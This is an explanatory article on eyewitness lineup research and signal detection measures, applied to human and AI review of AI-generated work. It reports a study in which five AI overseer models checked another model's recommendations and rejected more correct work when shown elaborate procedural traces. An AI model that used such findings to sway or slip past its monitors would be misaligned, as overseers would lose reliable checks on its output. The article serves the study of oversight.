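# Simultaneous and sequential lineups, and what eyewitness science implies for human review of AI outputs

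## What a police lineup tests and how reviewing AI work resembles it

A police lineup tests an eyewitness's memory. The police place a suspect, who may or may not have committed the crime, among people they know to be innocent and ask the witness whether the culprit is there. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time and decides on each before seeing the next. The psychologists R. C. Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential form in 1985, and researchers have argued ever since over which form works better.

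DNA testing has cleared more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict about 70% of them, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a handbook chapter for American judges. While arguing over lineups, psychologists also developed a method, useful beyond lineups, for telling whether a procedure helps people recognise the culprit or only makes them more reluctant to choose anyone.

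A person who checks an AI system's work has a task similar to that of an eyewitness at a lineup. The reviewer compares an output with some standard and must say yes or no even though the evidence is inconclusive. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for this kind of human oversight where the stakes are high. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They propose to study it with signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Eyewitness researchers use the same theory, but beyond that the comparison is an analogy. Nobody appears to have tested lineup formats experimentally in the oversight of AI, so each step from faces to AI outputs has to be tested separately.

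### How a photo lineup works

Most American lineups today use photographs. The witness sees six, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people known to be innocent, whose pictures usually come from an existing database. The number six is mostly an American convention, and British police commonly use nine. Some places still hold live lineups, but they are difficult to arrange. The police may need probable cause to put an unwilling person in one, a lawyer may have to attend, and fillers who fit the witness's description are hard to find at short notice.

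In a "showup" the police present the suspect alone, and the witness can easily infer that they think he is guilty. A lineup adds fillers so that a witness who merely wants to help has no such clue, but this works only if the fillers are plausible. The National Academies describe the case of Uriah Courtney, who received a life sentence for an attack on a 16-year-old. Two witnesses described the attacker as white, brown-haired, about twenty-five and wearing a goatee. Three of the five fillers had no facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was more prominent than the facial hair of the other two. Both witnesses picked him. He served eight years before a DNA test excluded him and pointed to a man who lived near the scene.

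A simultaneous photo lineup is often a "six-pack", with two rows of three photos. In experiments it may be a web page, and participants in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces* saw the faces in a single row, with a "Yes, was present" button under each and another button to answer that none of these people was present. That last button is easy to overlook but important, because a witness may always choose nobody, and that is the right answer when the suspect is innocent.

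The sequential lineup has more rules than the simultaneous one. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version, in which the witness answers "yes" or "no" to each face. The first "yes" ends the procedure, which researchers call a stopping rule, and a witness who answers "no" to every face has rejected the lineup. Later variants let the witness see the remaining faces after a "yes", require the witness to see every face before making any decision, or allow a second viewing of the lineup.

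These details change what the procedure measures. Under a stopping rule, a witness who says "yes" too readily will often pick a filler before the culprit's photograph comes up, and then never see it. In the extreme case, simulated in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, a witness who accepts any face will take the first one, and so will find the culprit only when he comes first, one time in six. Without the rule, a witness can pick two or three people, and somebody has to decide what that means. Researchers have often avoided this problem by telling participants that only their first choice counts. In the sequential experiment in *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, by contrast, everyone saw all six faces whatever they had answered.

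Some administrators also hide how many faces are still to come. A witness who has turned down five faces and knows the sixth is the last has more reason to settle for it than one who expects to see more.

American police use both forms. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Lineups* (2007), an explainer from the research arm of the US Justice Department, described the simultaneous lineup as the usual American procedure. But in a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 61% of the American agencies that replied reported using sequential presentation, 24% reported using simultaneous, and 13% allowed either. Only 187 agencies replied, about 22% of those asked, so the exact shares are uncertain.

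### Six outcomes, of which the police can see three

The suspect is either guilty or innocent, and the witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or pick nobody, so there are six possible outcomes. Experimenters can tell all six apart because they staged the crime. They typically show participants a film of a mock crime and then an array that either contains the culprit (a culprit-present lineup) or has an innocent person in the culprit's place (a culprit-absent lineup). The list of outcomes in *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* follows this design.

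When the suspect is guilty and the witness picks him, that is a hit. If the witness picks a filler or nobody, the guilty suspect goes unidentified, which is a miss. When the suspect is innocent and the witness picks him anyway, that is a false alarm, and it is the error that can put the wrong person in prison. Turning down a lineup with an innocent suspect is correct. (Usage varies. Some researchers keep "miss" for the witness who picks nobody, and some count filler picks as false alarms too.)

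The police know less than the experimenter, because they see only which face the witness chose, if any. If the witness chose a filler, the police know the choice is wrong, because they already knew the filler was innocent. Nobody prosecutes the filler, and the police learn something about how far to trust the witness. If the witness chose the suspect, the police cannot tell whether the choice is a hit or a false alarm. If the witness chose nobody, the suspect may be innocent, or the witness may have forgotten the culprit's face.

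Fillers allow the police to recognise some mistaken identifications. A witness who remembers nothing but feels obliged to choose will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six from a lineup of six where nobody stands out. The other five times, the witness will pick a filler, and the police will know the choice is wrong. In a showup, every such guess would fall on the suspect. The one-in-six rate no longer holds if the suspect stands out, for example as the only person with a full goatee.

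### Evidence, criterion and discriminability

The National Academies break the witness's decision into two parts. The first is how similar the face in the photograph is to the face in memory. The second is the criterion, which is how much similarity the witness requires before saying "that's him". A listener cannot tell from a yes or no what the witness's criterion was. Two witnesses with equally good memories can look at the same photograph and give opposite answers because one is keen to help the police and the other dreads accusing an innocent person.

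Discriminability is how well a person or procedure separates the guilty from the innocent, regardless of where the criterion is set. If police persuade witnesses to be more careful, the witnesses will identify fewer innocent suspects but also fewer guilty ones. That may be a good trade, but it changes only the criterion, and the witnesses are no better at telling culprits from bystanders. Better discriminability would mean more hits at the same level of false alarms, or fewer false alarms at the same level of hits.

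The last basic term is the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. It depends on how the police choose their suspects, not on the witness. The National Academies cite a survey in which a significant fraction of American agencies believed they needed no evidence, or little more than a hunch, before putting someone in a lineup. The more often police act on hunches, the lower the base rate is likely to be, and the less an identification can be trusted, even from a witness with an excellent memory.

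### The reviewer in the witness's place

Suppose a programmer at an online shop reviews code written by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Customers who click "pay" twice are being charged twice. The agent receives the complaint and returns a sixty-line change with a note that all the tests pass. The programmer can approve the change or flag it as flawed.

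Suppose the agent stopped the double charges by discarding any second order for the same amount within a minute. This would also discard the second order of a customer who wanted to send the same present to two nieces. The tests do not cover that case, so the reviewer has to notice it by reading the change. A reviewer who flags the change scores a hit, and one who approves it scores a miss. If the change were sound, flagging it would be a false alarm, which is also an error and would waste an afternoon and lose some goodwill.

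If ten of a hundred changes are flawed, and the reviewer flags eight of those ten and eighteen of the ninety sound ones, only eight of the twenty-six flags are justified. If fifty of the hundred were flawed, the same reviewer, with the same habits and skill, would raise about fifty flags, of which about forty would be justified. The share of justified flags rises only because the base rate of flawed changes is higher, so judging the reviewer by that share would wrongly suggest that the reviewer had improved.

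Researchers have begun to measure how people check AI work in these terms. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. The first varied what participants learned before they started, and the second varied how the information looked during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, likewise use signal detection theory to model checking tasks in tests of how well job candidates work with AI. Such a test has to include sound work as well as flawed work, because a candidate who flagged everything would get full marks if only the errors caught were counted.

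Not everyone uses "hit" and "false alarm" the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls accepting correct AI advice a hit and accepting wrong advice a false alarm. Someone looking for flaws would call accepting wrong advice a miss.

With flaws as the thing to be found, the parts of a lineup and of a review correspond roughly as follows.

| In a lineup | In AI review |
|---|---|
| Witness | Reviewer |
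| Memory of the culprit | The standard that the work has to meet |
| Suspect, guilty or innocent | Output under review, flawed or sound |
| Filler | Item whose quality somebody already knows |
| Identifying the suspect | Flagging the output |
| "Not there" | "None is acceptable", when the reviewer chooses among several versions |

Ordinary code review has no fillers, so in that respect it is closer to a showup than to a lineup. The shop's records show that the reviewer approved the change, but nobody will know whether the approval was right until a customer complains about the nieces. Including an item of known quality would expose some of these errors, as a filler does. The comparison is loose, because a filler is always innocent and can only expose a witness who picks too freely. The shop could also plant a flaw in a change to test whether the reviewer approves too freely, which has no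 equivalent in a police lineup.

### Finding a flaw and choosing the best

The last row of the table is more complicated than it looks, because Kaesler and colleagues treat a lineup as two questions. The witness must decide whether the culprit is present and, if so, which face is the culprit's. The second question is fairly simple to answer, since the witness should choose the face that seems most familiar. The witness needs a criterion only for the first question, because that is the one that can lead to the answer "nobody".

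Reviewers of AI work face these questions separately, and people tend to confuse them. Checking the sixty lines for a flaw is a detection task. If the shop instead asks the agent for four versions of the fix and has the reviewer choose one, the task is comparison, which always produces a winner. Suppose all four versions drop genuine orders, but version C does so only for customers who are logged in. A reviewer who picks C has chosen the best of the four, but the shop has still installed a flawed change. Wells and other advocates of the sequential lineup had much the same worry about witnesses, who might pick whichever face looks most like the culprit when the culprit is absent.

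Adding "none is acceptable" to the reviewer's options brings back the detection question. But the reviewer is looking for a good version, while the witness is looking for a guilty face, so rejecting every option sends all four versions back, whereas a witness who says "not there" lets everyone go. The same lineup finding can therefore have opposite effects in AI review, depending on what the reviewer is looking for. Kaesler and colleagues found that witnesses tend to require more evidence before picking a face from a sequential lineup. If one-at-a-time review had the same effect, a reviewer looking for flaws would flag less and let more bad code reach customers, while a reviewer choosing a version to install would accept less and send more bad code back to the agent.

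## Measuring whether a review procedure detects better or only flags less

A team that counts only false alarms will think its reviewers have improved when they have only become more reluctant to flag outputs. To tell the difference, the team also needs the hit rate, which is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Signal detection theory uses both rates to calculate discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the criterion, c.

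### From two rates to d′ and c

The formulas are short:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.

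In the theory behind the formulas, each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from sound outputs form one bell curve, and those from flawed outputs form another that overlaps it but sits further up the scale. The reviewer flags everything above the criterion. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the criterion is c, which is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when the reviewer flags readily.

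The programmer at the online shop flagged 80% of the flawed changes and 20% of the sound ones. The z values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. Unlike the share of flags that are justified, d′ and c don't change with the base rate.

Now suppose that the shop has two reviewers, Ana and Ben, and that Ana is the better one.

| Reviewer | Sound work flagged | Flaws caught | d′ | c | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate |
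|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, flagging freely | 20% | 74% | 1.5 | 0.09 | 3.7 |
| Ana, flagging sparingly | 5% | 44% | 1.5 | 0.89 | 8.8 |
| Ben, flagging sparingly | 5% | 33% | 1.2 | 1.04 | 6.6 |

The last column is the diagnosticity ratio, which eyewitness researchers used for decades to compare lineups. Ana's ratio more than doubles when she flags sparingly, although she is no better at telling flawed work from sound. Ben is worse at telling them apart, yet his ratio is higher than Ana's when she flags freely. A team that chose reviewers by this ratio would then replace Ana with Ben. It would do better to ask Ana to flag less, because at Ben's false-alarm rate she catches 44% of the flaws and he catches 33%.

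### Tracing the ROC curve from confidence ratings

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion Ana might use. Each row of the table gives one point on such a curve. Researchers can trace the curve by telling some people to choose freely and others to choose only when certain, but it is easier to ask everyone how confident they are.

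In *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures Using ROC Analysis*, Gronlund, Wixted and Mickes work through the steps with invented ratings, chosen to fit the sequential results that Lindsay and Wells reported in 1985. They imagine 100 witnesses who see a guilty suspect and 100 who see an innocent one, and each witness who identifies someone gives a rating from 1 to 7. Counting every identification of a suspect gives 50 hits and 17 false alarms, which is the top point of the curve. Identifications rated 1 are little more than guesses, so they are next treated as if the witness had chosen nobody, which leaves 46 hits and 14 false alarms. Dropping the 2s leaves 43 and 12, and so on until only the 7s remain, with 6 hits and 1 false alarm. Across the seven points, the diagnosticity ratio rises from 2.94 to 6.00, even though the witnesses and the lineup stay the same.

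Rotello and Chen explain the climb geometrically in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*. All pairs of rates with the same ratio lie on a straight line through the origin. Real ROC curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so a witness who becomes more cautious moves down the curve onto steeper and steeper lines.

A procedure with a higher curve gives more hits at the same false-alarm rate. The area under the curve summarizes its height, but researchers can measure only part of that area for lineups. In a fair lineup of six, five of every six guesses land on fillers, so the false-alarm rate cannot pass about 17%. Two procedures also rarely reach the same maximum. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, therefore recommend measuring both areas from zero up to the lower of the two maximum false-alarm rates. In their made-up example,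 a sequential lineup reaches a false-alarm rate of 3.8% with a hit rate of 30.4%, a ratio of 8.0 hits per false alarm. The simultaneous lineup has a lower overall ratio, 7.3, but its hit rate is 34.6% at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, so it is the better procedure in that range.

The partial area doesn't measure performance at higher false-alarm rates, where the ranking might reverse. If the curves cross within the measured range, the procedure with the larger area is worse at some thresholds. The curves are therefore worth examining along with the areas.

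Ordinary AI review has no fillers to cap the false-alarm rate, so a team can measure the whole area under the ROC curve if reviewers rate their confidence on the outputs they pass as well as on those they flag. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one. A reviewer who guesses at random would score 50%. If the reviewer's suspicion of flawed and sound outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, the team can calculate the area from d′. It is about 86% for Ana and 80% for Ben.

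### How the ratio favoured sequential lineups

In the 1985 experiment, witnesses identified the guilty suspect in 58% of simultaneous lineups and 50% of sequential ones. They identified the innocent suspect in 43% of simultaneous lineups and 17% of sequential ones. The ratio of guilty to innocent identifications was therefore 1.35 for simultaneous lineups and 2.94 for sequential ones, so the sequential lineup appears clearly better.

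The ratio is the factor by which an identification multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty. Wixted and Mickes calculate that if half of the suspects are guilty, an identification from the sequential lineup would be right about 75% of the time, and one from the simultaneous lineup about 58%. A juror deciding how far to believe an identification needs the ratio. But police choosing a procedure need to know whether it helps witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Witnesses choose less often from sequential lineups, which could raise the ratio even if they were no better at telling the two apart.

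Gronlund and colleagues show that the 1985 rates are consistent with a higher curve for the sequential lineup, a higher curve for the simultaneous lineup, or a single curve for both. A single curve would mean that the sequential lineup only made witnesses more cautious. The formula for d′ gives 0.95 for the sequential lineup and 0.38 for the simultaneous one, so by that measure the sequential lineup detected better in this experiment. (Gronlund and colleagues print 1.58 and 0.61, which are close to the values obtained by using log-odds instead of z.) They still consider the result ambiguous, because d′ from a single pair of rates depends on a model of people judging one item at a time. Experiments that recorded whole curves have since tended to favour simultaneous lineups.

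### Disputes over the measures

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed ROC analysis in 2014 as "a positive and promising step", but eyewitness researchers still argue about it. One dispute is whether to trust the area under the ROC curve or a d′ estimated from a model of memory, since the two can lead to different conclusions. Wixted and Mickes simulated a case in which guilty and innocent faces were further apart in memory in the sequential lineup (a d′ of 1.6 against 1.4), but each witness's criterion also varied from one decision to the next. That variation outweighed the higher d′, so the sequential curve came out lower. They argue that both measures are right, but that a memory researcher wants the d′, while a police chief should choose by the area because it shows how well witnesses actually sort suspects.

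Rotello and Chen also prefer the area to a d′ calculated from one pair of rates, because the two bell curves in recognition memory usually differ in width, which makes the calculated d′ change with the criterion. They go further than Wixted and Mickes in treating the area as a guide to people's underlying ability to discriminate, but their own simulations show that the area also depends on the rules of the procedure. With identical memories, a sequential lineup that ended at the first "yes" produced a lower curve than a simultaneous lineup. When witnesses could continue and replace their choice with a stronger match, the two procedures produced the same curve. A lower area can therefore come from a stopping rule or an unsteady criterion. The cause hardly matters to a team choosing a procedure, since the errors are real either way, but it does matter to a team that wants to know what to repair.

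Wells and other critics object that the usual lineup curve counts only picks of the suspect and treats a filler pick as if the witness had chosen nobody. Wixted and Mickes answer that picking a filler puts nobody in danger. Rotello and Chen add that the diagnosticity ratio also ignores filler picks, and that counting them as false alarms can mislead. They discuss an experiment in which fair lineups did better than biased ones when only suspect picks counted, but worse when filler picks counted too. The biased lineups did better on the second measure because some of their fillers looked so unlike the culprit that witnesses easily ruled them out.

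Filler picks still carry information, for instance about how much witnesses guess. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, use a model that draws on all six outcomes of a lineup. In the model, a witness who sees the culprit's lineup detects him with probability dP. A witness who does not detect him may pick him anyway because he stands out from the fillers, with probability b. Failing that, the witness may guess, with probability g, and in a lineup of six one guess in six falls on the suspect. The chance of a hit is then

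dP + (1 − dP) × [b + (1 − b) × g/6].

Culprit-absent lineups work the same way, except that a witness who detects the culprit's absence rejects the lineup. This model lets researchers distinguish a procedure that improves detection from one that only discourages guessing, but it assumes that detection is all or nothing.

The last dispute is about how to account for the seriousness of each kind of error. Rotello and Chen hold that seriousness and base rates should decide where to set the criterion and have no place in a measure of discriminability. The example of Ana and Ben shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that each reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound changes, and that a miss is ten times as serious as a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, Ana's errors total 280 when she flags freely and 565 when she flags sparingly, and Ben's total 675. If the weights are reversed,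 Ana's totals are 226 and 106, and Ben's is 117. The weights change how freely Ana should flag, but in both cases her lower total is below Ben's.

The argument for considering costs earlier is that the area under the curve averages over a range of thresholds, including some that a team would never use. If the curves cross, or if the team cannot easily change how readily its reviewers flag, the procedure with the larger area may cost more.

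### Oversight as a detection task

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to oversight and argue that features of the task, the AI system and the person can each affect either discriminability or the criterion. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A reviewer who cannot see the flaws needs better information or more training, while one who sees them but hesitates to report them may only need different instructions.

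They extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. This is harder, because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, and flagging the same output could be a hit by one standard and a false alarm by another. Detection is also only part of oversight, since even a reviewer with an excellent d′ prevents no harm if nobody acts on the flags. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count taking over when a system fails as part of oversight, and point out that error detection also depends on whether the available interventions work.

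Accuracy alone does not show which kind of error reviewers are making. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. As the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Those who first judged each recording without the AI did not get worse at that initial judgment, so the AI's bad advice probably caused the decline. The percentage correct does not show whether participants were missing more abnormal heart sounds or calling more normal ones abnormal.

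*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured sensitivity (d′) separately from the response criterion (c). In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools but saw no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present; their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who explored the evidence had about the same c as those working alone. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in d′.

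### Five AI overseers and the accounts attached to the work

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, which often comes with a "procedural trace", an account of the steps the first model supposedly took. A reassuring trace might lead the second model to check less thoroughly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and three models with downloadable weights, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B.

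The models checked restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. The overseer saw four candidates, seven excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The correct version recommended Le Sel, while the flawed version recommended Chateau West, which was too expensive. One excerpt complained of an $80 "substandard meal for two" there. Every flawed recommendation broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the overseer could always see the review that revealed the problem.

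Chen and colleagues then varied the trace. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a concise four-step summary, and some had a detailed version that went through each requirement in turn. The most elaborate version added an explicit claim to have re-checked one requirement, which in the flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed. In half of the runs each excerpt carried its restaurant's name, and in the other half none did. Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

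The overseers rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the flawed recommendations, regardless of the trace, and in 98% of those rejections they correctly named the broken requirement. Their treatment of correct recommendations did change. The following results are for excerpts without restaurant names, combined across all five models.

| Trace | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
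|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Qwen was the most susceptible. Without restaurant names, it wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. MiniMax went from 53% to 75% and Gemma from 37% to 58%. The two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. False rejections levelled off between the detailed trace and the longer one with the extra claim, so length alone does not explain the pattern.

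The missing names were part of the problem, since an overseer that cannot tell which restaurant charged $80 has some reason to doubt Le Sel. About 60% of the explanations for false rejections mentioned this difficulty, and none did once the excerpts had names. Adding names reduced Qwen's false rejection rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. The rate was only 25% with names and no trace, so the elaborate trace still made a large difference. In many of the remaining false rejections, the overseers rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met a requirement.

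Qwen's stated confidence would not have helped anyone find its mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when the model rightly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for right acceptances.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the criterion and left discriminability intact. The false rejections are clear, but this explanation of them is less certain. False alarms would also rise if an elaborate trace made correct work look more suspicious while flawed work looked as bad as ever, and that would be a loss of discriminability. Overseers caught nearly every flaw, so the hit rate was too close to its ceiling to distinguish the two explanations. Flaws that overseers caught only some of the time would make a better test. The study also covers only one kind of task, and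 its results may not hold for errors hidden from the overseer.

Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, providing a detailed trace instead of none would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms. The extra suspicion is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

### What a team should log

A team needs very little data to calculate d′ and c, but it has to collect the data for outputs that reviewers passed as well as those they flagged. If it investigates only the flagged outputs, it will never learn how many flaws got through. A thorough second check of a random sample of passed outputs can fill the gap. For each output in the comparison, the team should record:

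- whether it was flawed, and how somebody established this without relying on the reviewer's verdict
- the reviewer's verdict, with "not sure" as a separate answer
- the reviewer's confidence, given before anyone reveals the right answer, for passes as well as flags
- the flaw that the reviewer named, so that a flag raised for the wrong reason does not pass for real detection
- who reviewed it, in which format, and what else was on the screen, including any trace

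The team should decide in advance how to treat "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, reported these answers separately and left them out of d′. The team could instead treat them as the middle of the confidence scale, which keeps them in the ROC curve.

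It should also keep the raw counts and not just percentages, because a rate of 0 or 100% has no finite z. This happens often when a test contains few flaws. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total:

hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed outputs + 1)

false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1)

With the correction, a reviewer who catches all ten flaws and flags four of forty sound outputs has a hit rate of 95.5%, a false-alarm rate of 11.0%, and a d′ of 2.9. The correction makes the calculation possible, but the d′ for a perfect hit rate now depends on how many flaws the test contained. This also affects the d′ of 2.66 for detailed traces in the study of AI overseers, who made about 285 judgments of flawed work without a miss. With ten times as many judgments and the same uncorrected rates, d′ would have been about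 3.3.

Small tests are also imprecise. For a reviewer who catches eight of ten flaws and flags four of forty sound outputs, the standard error of d′ is about 0.5, which is larger than the difference between Ana and Ben. To tell them apart reliably, the shop would need each to review more than 300 flawed and 300 sound changes.

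## Showing faces one at a time or together: the lineup evidence

For about 25 years, most eyewitness researchers thought the sequential lineup was better. Opinion has since moved towards the simultaneous lineup, first because researchers began to measure discriminability instead of the diagnosticity ratio, and later because they tested the sequential lineup as police use it.

### The rise of the sequential lineup

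For their 1985 paper, Lindsay and Wells staged a crime in front of 243 unsuspecting witnesses, then showed them photographs either together or one at a time. In some lineups, an innocent lookalike replaced the culprit. Showing the faces one at a time cut identifications of the lookalike by more than half and reduced identifications of the culprit only slightly. Reformers had hoped for such a result, and other laboratories soon repeated the comparison.

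In 2001 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 30 such comparisons, with a little over 4,000 participants. When the culprit was in the lineup, 50% of witnesses picked him from a simultaneous lineup and 35% from a sequential one. When he was absent, 51% wrongly picked somebody from a simultaneous lineup and 28% from a sequential one. The sequential lineup therefore reduced both correct and mistaken identifications, and it reduced correct ones by more than the 1985 experiment had suggested.

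Ten years later Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells reviewed 72 tests. When the suspect was guilty, witnesses identified him in an average of 52% of simultaneous lineups and 44% of sequential ones. When the suspect was innocent, the averages were 28% and 15%. At these rates, if police tested 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, switching to sequential lineups would lead witnesses to identify eight fewer culprits and 13 fewer innocent people. The diagnosticity ratio rose from 1.86 to 2.93. The reviewers accepted that witnesses might simply be less willing to choose someone from a sequential lineup, but they still took the higher ratio as evidence that the sequential lineup was superior.

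Mickes, Flowe and Wixted objected in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* that this counts one fact twice, because the ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious. Neither the 1985 rates nor the averages from the 72 tests show which format has the higher ROC curve.

Some researchers had raised the point a decade earlier, when American police were starting to change their practice. The National Institute of Justice's 1999 guidelines described identifications from sequential lineups as more reliable but did not recommend the format. New Jersey, the first state to build the guidelines into police training, then urged its officers to use sequential lineups where possible. In *Simultaneous v. Sequential Lineups*, Ebbesen and Flowe called this premature. They pooled 25 years of published experiments and found that a simple model could account for the results.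 In the model, witnesses compare each face with their memory in both formats, but demand a closer match when they see the faces one at a time. The model predicts that sequential lineups reduce both correct and false identifications, whereas the accepted view at the time was that they reduced only false ones. Both of Steblay's reviews support the model's prediction.

The National Research Council committee that endorsed ROC analysis also examined the field's quantitative reviews, including those on lineup format, in *Identifying the Culprit* (2014). None met all current standards for such reviews, and few met even half. The committee often found the underlying data hard to obtain or unclearly presented. It concluded that the reviews' findings might be biased and were less credible than it had hoped.

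### The first ROC experiments

Mickes and colleagues ran the first experiments to compare the two formats with ROC curves. Participants watched a film in which a young man steals a laptop from an empty office, with his face clearly visible as he leaves. They then solved anagrams to clear the face from immediate memory, and each saw one lineup.

The experimenters drew the fillers at random from a large set of Florida prison database photographs that matched the thief's description. In the sequential lineups, participants judged every face and rated their confidence each time, but the experimenters had told them only their first "yes" would count.

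Among 598 students tested in a laboratory, the partial area under the curve was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a statistically significant difference. Among 631 people tested online, the areas were 0.22 and 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a third experiment, with 556 people, the researchers made the lineups unfair on purpose. They created the innocent suspect by editing a photograph of the thief, changing his hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape. Earlier work had suggested that sequential lineups were most useful when an innocent suspect happens to look like the culprit. Witnesses picked this man in 26% of simultaneous lineups and 22% of sequential ones, far more often than any one filler, but the ROC curves for the two formats were about the same.

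Only one of the three experiments therefore showed a clear advantage for the simultaneous lineup, and none supported the sequential lineup. The rule that the first "yes" counts may have produced some of that advantage. When the researchers also accepted a later, more confident choice of the thief, the gap between the internet groups nearly vanished, though the gap in the laboratory remained.

The internet experiment also shows how the older research could have favoured the wrong procedure. Suppose witnesses pick someone from a simultaneous lineup whenever they are at least 10% confident, but need 60% confidence to pick from a sequential one.

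| Procedure | Lowest confidence counted | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 10% | 53% | 9.8% | 5.4 |
| Sequential | 60% | 36% | 5.6% | 6.4 |
| Simultaneous | 70% | 43% | 5.7% | 7.6 |

Police who want a false-alarm rate below 6% could keep the simultaneous lineup and disregard identifications made with less than 70% confidence. They would then identify 43% of the culprits, instead of 36% with the sequential lineup. A researcher who saw only the first two rows would miss this option and prefer the sequential lineup.

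### Trials with real witnesses

Participants in these experiments know that their answers won't send anyone to prison. By 2011, researchers on both sides wanted to know how real witnesses behave. *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*, a project report for the US Justice Department, argued that after more than 70 laboratory tests it was time to test the sequential lineup in the field.

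In 2006 the state of Illinois reported on a large field trial of lineups in Chicago, Evanston and Joliet. Witnesses picked the suspect in 60% of simultaneous lineups and 45% of sequential ones, and picked a filler in 3% and 9% respectively. The sequential lineup did worse on both measures. But the officers who ran the simultaneous lineups knew which photograph was the suspect's, while those who ran the sequential lineups did not. An officer who knows can unintentionally steer a witness towards the suspect, which would produce more suspect picks and fewer filler picks whether or not the suspect was guilty. Because the trial changed both the lineup format and what the officers knew, it provides little evidence about the effect of either.

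Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2015), in *Double-Blind Photo Lineups Using Actual Eyewitnesses*, avoided this problem. They randomly assigned 494 witnesses in four police jurisdictions to one format or the other, showed the photographs on laptops, and kept the officers from knowing who the suspect was. As in police practice, witnesses shown a sequential lineup did not know how many photographs were coming, saw the rest even after a "yes", and had to settle on one person if they had picked several. About 25% of witnesses identified the suspect, with no significant difference between the formats, but 18% picked a filler from a simultaneous lineup, compared with 11% from a sequential one.

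Filler picks are the only errors a field trial can count with certainty, so this result favours the sequential lineup. It is the best evidence for the format from real witnesses, although the difference is modest.

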